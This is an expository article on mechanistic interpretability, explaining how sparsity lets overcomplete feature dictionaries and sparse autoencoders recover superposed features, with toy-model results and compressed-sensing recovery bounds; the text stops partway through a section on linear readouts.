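# Why sparsity makes overcomplete feature dictionaries feasible in neural network interpretability

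## Features, dictionaries and the two meanings of sparsity

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by breaking its internal workings into parts that a person can understand. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of d numbers, called the activation vector. These numbers are easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because a single entry in the list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

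Many researchers therefore no longer treat the neuron as the unit of meaning. Instead, they write the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions. Each direction is a list of d numbers, the same for every token, and stands for one feature, a property of the input that the network supposedly represents. Its weight, or coefficient, gives the strength of that feature on the current token. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it is usually overcomplete, which means that it has more directions than the vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. With an overcomplete dictionary, the same vector can be written in far too many ways, so the description seems worthless without a further constraint.

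### More unknowns than equations

Suppose the m directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are already known and only the coefficients are missing. Matching the activation vector x entry by entry gives d equations in m unknowns:

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_m w_m$$

When m is larger than d, a vector x that has one solution has infinitely many. Some set of coefficients, not all zero, makes the directions add up to zero, and adding any multiple of those coefficients to a solution leaves x unchanged. With 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, the solutions for a single vector form a space of at least 130,560 dimensions.

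Even with only three directions in a plane, many different sets of coefficients can produce the same point. Suppose the directions have length one and point 120° apart, so that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$. The coefficients (2, 0, 0) give the point two units out along $w_1$, but so do (3, 1, 1), (12, 10, 10) and, in general, (2+t, t, t) for any number t.

Choosing among these solutions requires a further rule. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) compares two, using a similar picture of data along three axes in a plane. The textbook rule, the pseudoinverse, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For the point above, this is (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), which involves all three directions although the point lies exactly on one of them. The other rule minimizes the sum of absolute values, the L1 norm, and gives (2, 0, 0). Its solutions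 are sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero, and at most d are nonzero. The paper also fits a 64-sample snippet of speech with 128 waveforms, where the sum-of-squares rule needed a far greater number of sizeable coefficients than the L1 rule.

Preferring the sparse answer assumes that few directions were active when the data were generated. If only $w_1$ was active, (2, 0, 0) is correct. If all three were active at equal strength, they cancel at the origin, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method can distinguish that case from one in which nothing was active. If two directions may be active and coefficients can have either sign, any pair of the three can produce any point in the plane, so "at most two" generally leaves three candidates, where "at most one" leaves a single one. Theorems on sparse recovery address how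 few entries must be active in high dimensions.

### Why a network's activations might be such a sum

Feature dictionaries rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) splits it into two parts: a network's activations decompose into features that can be understood independently, and each feature corresponds to a direction. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activation vector at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the activation vector has to be a linear function of the feature strengths.

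There are decent reasons to expect networks to store features linearly. In word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A neuron in the next layer can also read a linearly stored feature in one step, which it could not do with most other formats. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) adds a theoretical argument that networks trained for classification recover the underlying variables of their data up to a linear transformation. The definition of a feature is much less settled. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

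The hypothesis allows more than d features. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions has put them in superposition, and the features then interfere with each other. In the plane example, the natural way to read off a feature is to take the dot product of x with its direction. For the point at $2w_1$, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative readings are spurious, and replacing negative numbers with zero removes them. When $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the same step leaves the correct two features, but at half their true strength. Small networks trained on sparse artificial features do learn arrangements like this.

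Superposition is a leading explanation of neurons with mixed responses, but such neurons can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating back recovers them fully.

If features outnumber dimensions, the standard tools for finding structure in data cannot find them all. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and there can be at most d of these. Independent component analysis doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, but Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) note in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* that it too can find no more directions than there are input dimensions.

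### From image patches to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding came out of vision science. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field represented small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. They conjectured that any one image needs only a few descriptors from a large set. Their algorithm minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grew when activity spread over many coefficients. The learned patterns were localised and oriented, like the stimuli that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to, whereas principal components of the same kind of images were not localised. On artificial images built from known components, including non-perpendicular ones, the algorithm recovered those components.

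That first dictionary had 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete, though the algorithm allowed for it. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When patterns overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones needed to represent a given image, and the coefficients are no longer a linear function of the image.

Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. The version that spread began a year later with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from an AI company that openly presented the work as unfinished. It dispensed with the separate optimisation for every input and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. In current notation an SAE computes

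$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder on the left turns the d numbers of x into m activations, using a weight matrix, two offsets and a function σ that sets many of the results to zero. The decoder on the right adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by those activations, and these columns are the dictionary. Each of the m entries, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep that word apart from "feature", since a latent may or may not match anything that the network represents. Training on a large sample of activation vectors minimises, in the original form,

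$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its activations.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they set the number of active latents:

- In an L1 SAE, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, and the trainer raises or lowers λ until roughly the desired number of latents is active.
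- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b tokens, so that k is the average and single tokens can have more or fewer.
- A JumpReLU SAE passes an activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and a coefficient in the loss again steers the resulting number.

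In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues preferred TopK partly because the L1 penalty pulls every positive activation towards zero, including the ones that should be large.

An SAE is less powerful than the algorithms mathematicians have for this problem, because its encoder makes one pass and cannot revise its estimate. Bricken and colleagues knew this when they chose it. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, and they had 8 billion activation vectors to process. They also worried that stronger algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the network's own.

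Conjecture tested the idea on artificial vectors built from twice as many known directions as dimensions. The features varied in frequency and were correlated. A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the true directions, provided the penalty was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. Dictionaries up to eight times too large worked nearly as well. When the penalty was too weak, the reconstruction was good but the directions were wrong, as expected from the counting argument. Vectors from a small language model behaved differently enough that the team drew no conclusions about them.

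The following year two groups reported more encouraging results on real models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied the larger Pythia models. Another language model described each direction and used the description to predict where the direction would fire. SAE directions scored better on this test than neurons, random directions or principal components, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. By 2024 Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

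### Sparse per token and sparse per feature

"Sparsity" can refer to two quantities. The first is the number of latents active on a token, and its average over all tokens is L0. The second is the share of tokens on which a latent fires, called its firing density. A latent is dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, say more than 10%.

A simple count connects the two. Picture a table with a row for each of N tokens and a column for each of m latents, and put a 1 wherever a latent fires. Adding up the rows gives N × L0 ones. Adding up the columns gives N times the sum of the densities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. It is the same table, so

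$$L0 = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m$$

and the mean density is L0/m. This holds however strongly the latents are correlated. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100 has a mean density of 0.3%, or one token in 328.

An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100 has a mean density of about 0.3%, but individual latents can be much denser. Fifty latents could fire on every token and account for half of the L0, while the other 32,718 each fired on about 0.15% of tokens. Fewer than 1,000 latents can have a density above 10%, because 1,000 such latents would exceed an L0 of 100 by themselves. Gao and colleagues trained a much less sparse SAE, with 2,048 latents and 512 active at a time. Its mean density is therefore 25%, and many of its latents were extremely dense.

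Even if every feature is rare, many can be active on the same token. If a network had a million features and each appeared on just 1% of tokens, an average token would have 10,000 active features, about ten times the 1,024 dimensions of the activation vectors that Cunningham and colleagues took from Pythia-410M. Experiments on small networks usually fix the probability that each feature is active, while recovery theorems usually limit k, the number of features active on one input. Relating the two kinds of result therefore requires knowing m, the total number of features.

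### Which features, which directions, and whose

Three questions about a dictionary are easily confused. The easiest is which directions are active on a given input when the directions are already known. This was the problem in the plane example. Lewicki and Olshausen compared it to perception and distinguished it from learning the dictionary, which they compared to the development or evolution of a visual system.

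Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, so it also matters whether the activation vectors determine them. The dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix the directions up to reordering and rescaling. Shi and colleagues stress that a decoder may read feature values accurately while the directions that generated the data remain undetermined.

It is unclear whether the learned directions are the ones that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Interventions provide some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues edited Pythia-410M's activations so that it would complete a sentence with a different person's name, and for the same shift in output they had to change fewer SAE latents than principal components. A dictionary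 trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This result favours sparse directions, but only over the alternatives tried. Sparsity and good reconstruction would not be enough evidence on their own. Gao and colleagues observe that a dictionary of unlimited size could cover the space densely with directions and reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, yet reveal nothing about the network's structure.

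## Small trained networks: when features come to share dimensions

Nobody knows a language model's true features, but in a small artificial task the experimenter chooses them. The experimenter also decides how often each feature is active, then trains a network that has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. The experimenter can then see from the weights which features the network stored and which of them overlap. Such experiments can show when superposition helps a network, but because they assume that features exist, they cannot show that the properties of real text form a list of features, or how sparse that list would be.

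If a network leaves a feature out, it makes an error whenever that feature is active, whereas storing the feature on a direction that overlaps with another feature's causes an error mainly when both are active at once. If two independent features are each active with probability p, the error from omission grows with p and the error from overlap with p², so the rarer the features are, the less error overlap causes compared with omission.

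### A network that has to compress

Elhage and colleagues gave their network m feature values $f_1, \dots, f_m$. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network squeezes the values into d numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$x = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_m w_m, \qquad \hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The network is a tied autoencoder, which means that the same direction $w_i$ both writes feature i into x and reads it out again. Multiplying out the reading before the ReLU gives

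$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = \lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j) f_j + b_i$$

The sum in the middle is the interference. A negative offset $b_i$ can cancel small amounts of it for a stored feature, while the offset for a dropped feature lets the network output that feature's average value. Training minimizes the squared error $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ represents how much the feature would matter to a real task.

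Without the ReLU, the network stores the d most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. When features are independent, a linear network never lowers its loss by storing more than d of them. The ReLU network also stores only the top d when the features are dense. In a run with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, and every feature was active on every input. The ReLU network stored the top five in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen.

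As Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the network stored more than five features. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones last. At first they shared in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions along the same line. A larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly.

### Two features in one dimension

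Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a network with one dimension and two independent features. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The network can store the features as +1 and −1, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU(x) then reads out the first feature and ReLU(−x) the second.

| Features on | Probability | x | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1−p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
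| first only | p(1−p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1−p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing causes an error only when both features are active, so its average error is 2p². Keeping the first feature and always reading the second as zero gives an average error of p. At p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.02, while dropping the second feature gives 0.1. At p = 0.5 both errors are 0.5, and for denser features dropping gives the smaller error.

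How well each shared feature survives depends on the readout. The ReLU's error on one feature is p² and the feature's variance is p(1−p), so the share of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, but zero at p = 0.5. A linear readout can't do better than one half at any p, because half of the variance of x comes from the other feature and only a nonlinear step can remove it. Researchers often test whether a network encodes a property by fitting a linear readout, or probe. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a poor score on this test does not mean that the feature is absent.

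The break-even point of one half favors sharing because it assumes that a dropped feature is read as zero, which is a poor guess. Guessing the feature's mean, p, reduces the loss from p to p(1−p), and sharing then has the lower loss only below p = 1/3. But the trained network can also adjust its offsets for shared features. At p = 0.4, when x is 0, both features are on with probability 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Reading each as 0.31 instead of 0, with the weights shortened so that a lone active feature still reads 1, reduces the loss from sharing from 0.32 to 0.22. Dropping one feature and guessing its mean gives a loss of 0.24. With the best offsets for both options, the break-even point returns to one half.

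### The phase diagram

Sharing is less attractive when the features differ in importance. Suppose that errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Dropping the less important feature and reading it as zero gives a loss of p or Ip, whichever is smaller, while sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². If the features are equally important, sharing has the lower loss below p = 1/2, as before, but if one matters ten times as much as the other, it has the lower loss only below p = 1/11.

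Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training networks with different feature importances and densities. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The phase diagram has three regions, in which the network drops the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the dimension to itself. The boundaries are sharp, and calculating the loss of each option and picking the lowest gives the same three regions. With three features in two dimensions there are more options, since the third feature can share a dimension with one of the others or have its own while the other two share.

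The dense corner of the diagram is more complicated than it looks. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the offsets. He found another solution when both features are dense and important, in which they lie on the same side of the line with nearly equal weights. The network then stores roughly their sum and cannot tell them apart.

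With many equally important features the network also forms more elaborate arrangements. Elhage and colleagues put 400 features into 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each one occupied:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2, each of three directions 120° apart in a plane scores 2/3, and each corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. As sparsity increased, the average score stayed near 1/2 over a wide range because antipodal pairs work so well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model, but thought superposition was more likely to carry over to real networks.

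Changing the density of a single feature also changes how the features are arranged. Five equal features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. If one becomes denser, the other four move away from it. If it becomes sparser, they move toward it, and eventually the network stops representing it and arranges the other four as two antipodal pairs. So a feature that fires often among rare ones gets less interference, while its neighbours get more. When every feature is dense, by contrast, the network leaves most of them out.

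### How sparse is sparse enough?

The threshold depends heavily on the features' values. In the two-feature example, the features cancelled when both were active because both had strength 1. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, as in Elhage and colleagues' inputs, x still contains the difference between them. Sharing then gives an expected squared error of p²/3, while dropping one feature gives p/3 − p²/4 if the network guesses that feature's mean. Sharing therefore has the lower error for p below 4/7, even without adjusting the offsets of the shared features.

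Features in trained networks can share dimensions at even higher densities. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the sweep over sparsity levels. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features were in superposition when each was zero on only 30% of inputs. With four or eight times as many, the shift to superposition came when each feature was zero on around 60% of inputs. With equal numbers of features and dimensions, no features shared dimensions at any sparsity level.

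That replication also showed that the standard cut-off for $D_i$ can count features as dropped when the network still represents them. With 160 very sparse features in 20 dimensions, each had a $D_i$ of about 0.08, low enough for all 160 to count as dropped, even though their weight vectors were longer than those of features with a dimension to themselves.

A more exact condition comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, who studied computation instead of storage. Their network has to output a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, using fewer neurons than there are features, and each neuron squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best offset, the expected loss is

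$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum measures how far the network is from giving each squared feature its proper weight $v_i$. The second penalizes products of different features, which are absent from the correct answer but appear when feature directions overlap. The number κ is the fourth moment, or kurtosis, of a feature's values, and it is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Since κ multiplies only the first sum, when κ is high the network can lower its total loss by reducing that sum, even if this adds some unwanted products.

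The critical value is 3. At or below 3, each additional fraction of a dimension benefits a feature at least as much as the previous one, so the best allocation gives a whole dimension to each of the d most important features and nothing to the others. Above 3, the returns diminish and it becomes worthwhile to spread dimensions across several features, though the most important features may still get a whole dimension each and the least important may get nothing.

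If a feature is active with probability p, its kurtosis κ is 1/p times the kurtosis of its active values. Sharing requires κ above 3. If the active values are +1 or −1 with equal chance, κ is 1/p, so p must be below 1/3. If they are spread uniformly around zero, κ is 1.8/p and p must be below 0.6. If their distribution is bell-shaped, κ is 3/p and any p below 1 is enough. Infrequent firing therefore raises kurtosis, but a feature that fires often can also have high kurtosis if its strength varies enough.

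The activation function and the loss also affect when features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues compared their model with the autoencoder, using squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) as activation functions. Their model kept the same general diagram with all three, with an abrupt switch for dense features and a gradual one for sparse features. Features shared dimensions over a wider region in the autoencoder. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder put a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which never happened in their model. These thresholds do not apply to a language model, which is trained to predict text and has no list of features to reconstruct.

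### Features that occur together

All the calculations so far assume independent features. If two features always appeared together, the probability of joint activity would be p instead of p², and an antipodal pair would be about the worst way to store them. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, the network gave correlated features perpendicular directions when there was room, used neighbouring directions when there was less, and merged the features into one direction, their principal component, when there was less still.

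Neighbouring directions can even help. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same passages and have similar directions, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is likely to be present too. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on real word statistics. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs of text, so the experimenters still chose the features, but the correlations came from real text.

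For example, the network barely reconstructed the band members' surnames and the word "Beatles" when they were presented alone, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A negative offset and the ReLU kept the reading for "Beatles" low in similar passages without the word. Using context helps the network but makes the reading harder to interpret, because it is partly inferred from other words.

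Correlations between features also change how the network arranges them. Prieto and colleagues first tried twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. The ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. In the network trained on text, the twelve months formed a circle in 1,000 dimensions, and a linear readout explained 98% of their variance although none of their directions were perpendicular.

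Networks can therefore use correlation as well as sparsity to store more features than dimensions. Strongly correlated features vary along fewer independent directions than their number suggests, which even a linear network can exploit. Tight compression favours this solution, and so does weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours it because projecting the features onto d common dimensions needs squared weights that total only d, while filtering out interference needs a direction of roughly unit length for each feature, for a total of about m. In the text experiment, words of similar meaning clustered together at 200 dimensions and less so at 800, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back.

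### From a few features to thousands

With thousands of features, the interference from the active ones adds up. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on an average input. Narrow networks stored some features at nearly equal strength and gave the rest almost no weight, although nothing distinguished the two groups before training. Even these networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Wider networks stored more features, and at a critical width they stored all of them. When the features differed in frequency, the networks tended to store the more frequent ones first.

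For k active features out of m, with k much smaller than m, Guo and colleagues derive a critical width proportional to k log(m/k), and their results from trained networks match it. With 50 active features out of 10,000, k log(m/k) is about 265, and the critical width is a constant multiple of that. Doubling the total number of features adds about 35 to the 265, and doubling the number active at once adds about 196. The formula has the same form as a classical result on recovering a sparse list of numbers from a small number of random measurements.

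## Theorems for a known dictionary: finding which features are active

That classical result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from far fewer measurements. Engineers in that field design their own measurements, so they know the directions. Suppose an interpretability researcher also knows the directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, each of length one, and let W be the d × m matrix with these directions as its columns. An activation vector is then x = Wa, where only the coefficients a are unknown. A list of coefficients is k-sparse if at most k of them are nonzero.

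### When only one sparse answer fits

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some weights that are not all zero. If k is less than half the spark, every activation vector has at most one k-sparse description.

To prove this, suppose a and b are both k-sparse and Wa = Wb. Then W(a − b) = 0, and a − b has at most 2k nonzero entries. Since 2k is less than the spark, 2k or fewer directions can cancel only if all their weights are zero, so a = b. The condition cannot be loosened, because if 2k or fewer directions did cancel with nonzero weights, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation would give one vector with two different k-sparse descriptions.

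For three unit vectors at 120° in a plane, any two are independent but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of only one active feature. If coefficients cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, two active features are also recoverable. The directions divide the plane into three wedges, and a point in the wedge between $w_1$ and $w_2$ can be written in only one way using at most two directions with positive weights. Three equally active features still cannot be distinguished from no active features, because they sum to zero.

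In d dimensions any d + 1 directions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and random directions reach this maximum with probability one. With d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, sizes that occur in SAEs for small language models, a sparse description using random directions would be unique for up to 1,152 active features. This guarantee has limited practical use because two very different codes could still produce almost the same activation vector, so a little noise could lead to recovering the wrong one. The theorem also gives no method for finding the code other than trying combinations of directions.

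### Overlap between pairs of directions

The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a k-sparse description is unique, and that minimizing the L1 norm finds it, if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Uniqueness follows from a bound on the spark. Suppose a weighted sum of s directions is zero, and take its dot product with the direction that has the largest weight. That direction contributes its full weight, and each of the other s − 1 contributes at most μ times as much, so they can cancel it only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ. For the three directions at 120°, μ is 1/2 and the condition is k < 1.5, which again allows one active feature.

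When m exceeds d, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the m × m table of dot products between directions. The table has m ones on its diagonal and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to m. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the squares of the other m(m − 1) entries, and the largest of these squares is at least their average.

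In the example, the coherence is at least 0.0193, so the Donoho–Elad guarantee covers at most 26 active features. Dictionary size hardly affects this limit. Even with infinitely many directions, the Welch bound would rise only to 1/√d, or 1/48, and the guarantee would cover at most 24. For large dictionaries, the guarantee requires roughly 4k² dimensions to cover k active features.

For actual dictionaries, the guarantee falls well short of 26 active features. With 16,384 random directions there are 134 million pairs, and the largest cosine among them is around 0.12, which reduces the guarantee to four active features. If a network gives "December" and "Christmas" directions with a cosine of 0.5, that one pair limits the guarantee to a single active feature, however the other 16,382 directions are arranged. Coherence gives a pessimistic guarantee because the calculation treats every overlap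 as if it were the largest one and adds them all with the same sign.

### Restricted isometry and L1 minimization

A better condition looks at whole sets of directions. W has the restricted isometry property of order k, with constant δ, if every k-sparse vector z satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Wz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

When δ is small, any k of the directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The difference between two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, so if the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, different codes give different activation vectors. The property also guarantees that codes that are far apart give activation vectors that are far apart, which the spark does not guarantee.

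The matching algorithm is the L1 rule from the plane example, known as basis pursuit:

$$\min_a \sum_i |a_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wa = x$$

Basis pursuit is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, unlike the search for the sparsest solution. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a sufficient condition for it to recover every k-sparse code exactly, with small noise causing only a small error. The condition is that the restricted isometry constant δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

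Random directions have the required property once d reaches a constant times k log(m/k). As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) state in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, there are therefore feature dictionaries with this many dimensions from which basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k². With 16,384 features, k log(m/k) is 134 for 20 active features and 510 for 100. If the constant were 2, 2,304 dimensions would be enough for about 280 active features, more than ten times as many as the coherence bound could guarantee. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so this only gives a rough sense of scale.

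A large trained dictionary has too many sets of directions for anyone to check the property by going through them all. Even with only ten active features in the example, there are about 10⁶⁶ sets of 20 directions. A network's directions are also not random draws. The theorem therefore shows that recovery is possible at this width, but not that any particular network's features are arranged to allow it.

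### Reading features with a dot product

The simplest way for a network layer to detect feature i is to take the dot product of x with the feature's direction $w_i$ and compare it with a threshold; the layer doesn't solve a linear program for each token. If feature i is inactive, the dot product is pure interference, the sum of $a_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$ over the active features j.

If the directions are independent and uniformly random, the cosine $w_i \cdot w_j$ has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Each coordinate averages zero, so its variance is also 1/d. With k active features of strength 1, the variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

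An active feature reads 1 plus interference, so 0.5 is a natural threshold. The number of false activations depends on how many standard deviations separate zero from 0.5. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, a Gaussian distribution gives these averages per token:

| Active features k | Standard deviation | Threshold in standard deviations | False activations | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
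| 20 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 0.0007 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 133 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 730 | 9 |

At k = 20, the readout produces one false activation in about 1,500 tokens. At k = 100, it still finds nearly every active feature, but more than half of the features it reports are false. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false activations at k = 100 to about one per token, but the readout then misses 17 of the 100 active features. Basis pursuit could still recover all 100 if the constant in its condition were below about 4.5.

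The threshold removes nearly all the interference because it sets small readings to zero. At k = 20, the interference on a single inactive feature is small, but there are 16,364 inactive features. Their squared interference adds up to about 142, while the squared strengths of the active features add up to only 20. A purely linear readout would keep all of this error. Choosing better reading directions helps only to a limited extent. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, no linear map can explain more than d/m of their total variance, which is 14% here.

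These counts assume the interference is Gaussian, which is reasonable for a sum of many small, independent terms. Vompa tested the approximation with up to 24 active features, 4,096 directions and 512 dimensions, in 40,000 trials per setting. The predicted failure rate got closer to the observed rate as failures became rare.

Equal strengths are a much less realistic assumption. In general, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so one feature of strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features of strength 1. Detecting a weak feature also requires a lower threshold, which produces more false activations.

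Learned directions overlap more than random ones, at least in one small model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces the restricted isometry property, which cannot be checked, with an approximate version that concerns only sets of latents that occur on real inputs. For each input, the paper takes the 2k latents with the strongest encoder responses and measures how far they are from perpendicular by summing each latent's squared cosines with the others and averaging these sums over the set. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this average would be about 0.10, and dictionaries trained on artificial data with independent random directions had about that value. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had 0.18, so its latents interfere about as much as random directions would with nearly twice as many features active.

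### The worst case for a linear readout

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of feature directions lets a linear readout work as well as basis pursuit if the readout has to work for every combination of k features. They distinguish linear representation, in which x is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which the dot product of x with some reading direction $b_i$ gives the strength of feature i to within an error ε. The reading direction $b_i$ may differ from the feature direction $w_i$.

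If every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1 must be readable in this way, the required number of dimensions lies between two bounds that nearly meet:

$$\text{a constant} \times \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \text{a constant} \times k^2 \log m$$

The constants depend on ε. For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues use random directions with coherence below ε/k, so the total interference from k features cannot exceed ε even if every contribution has the same sign.

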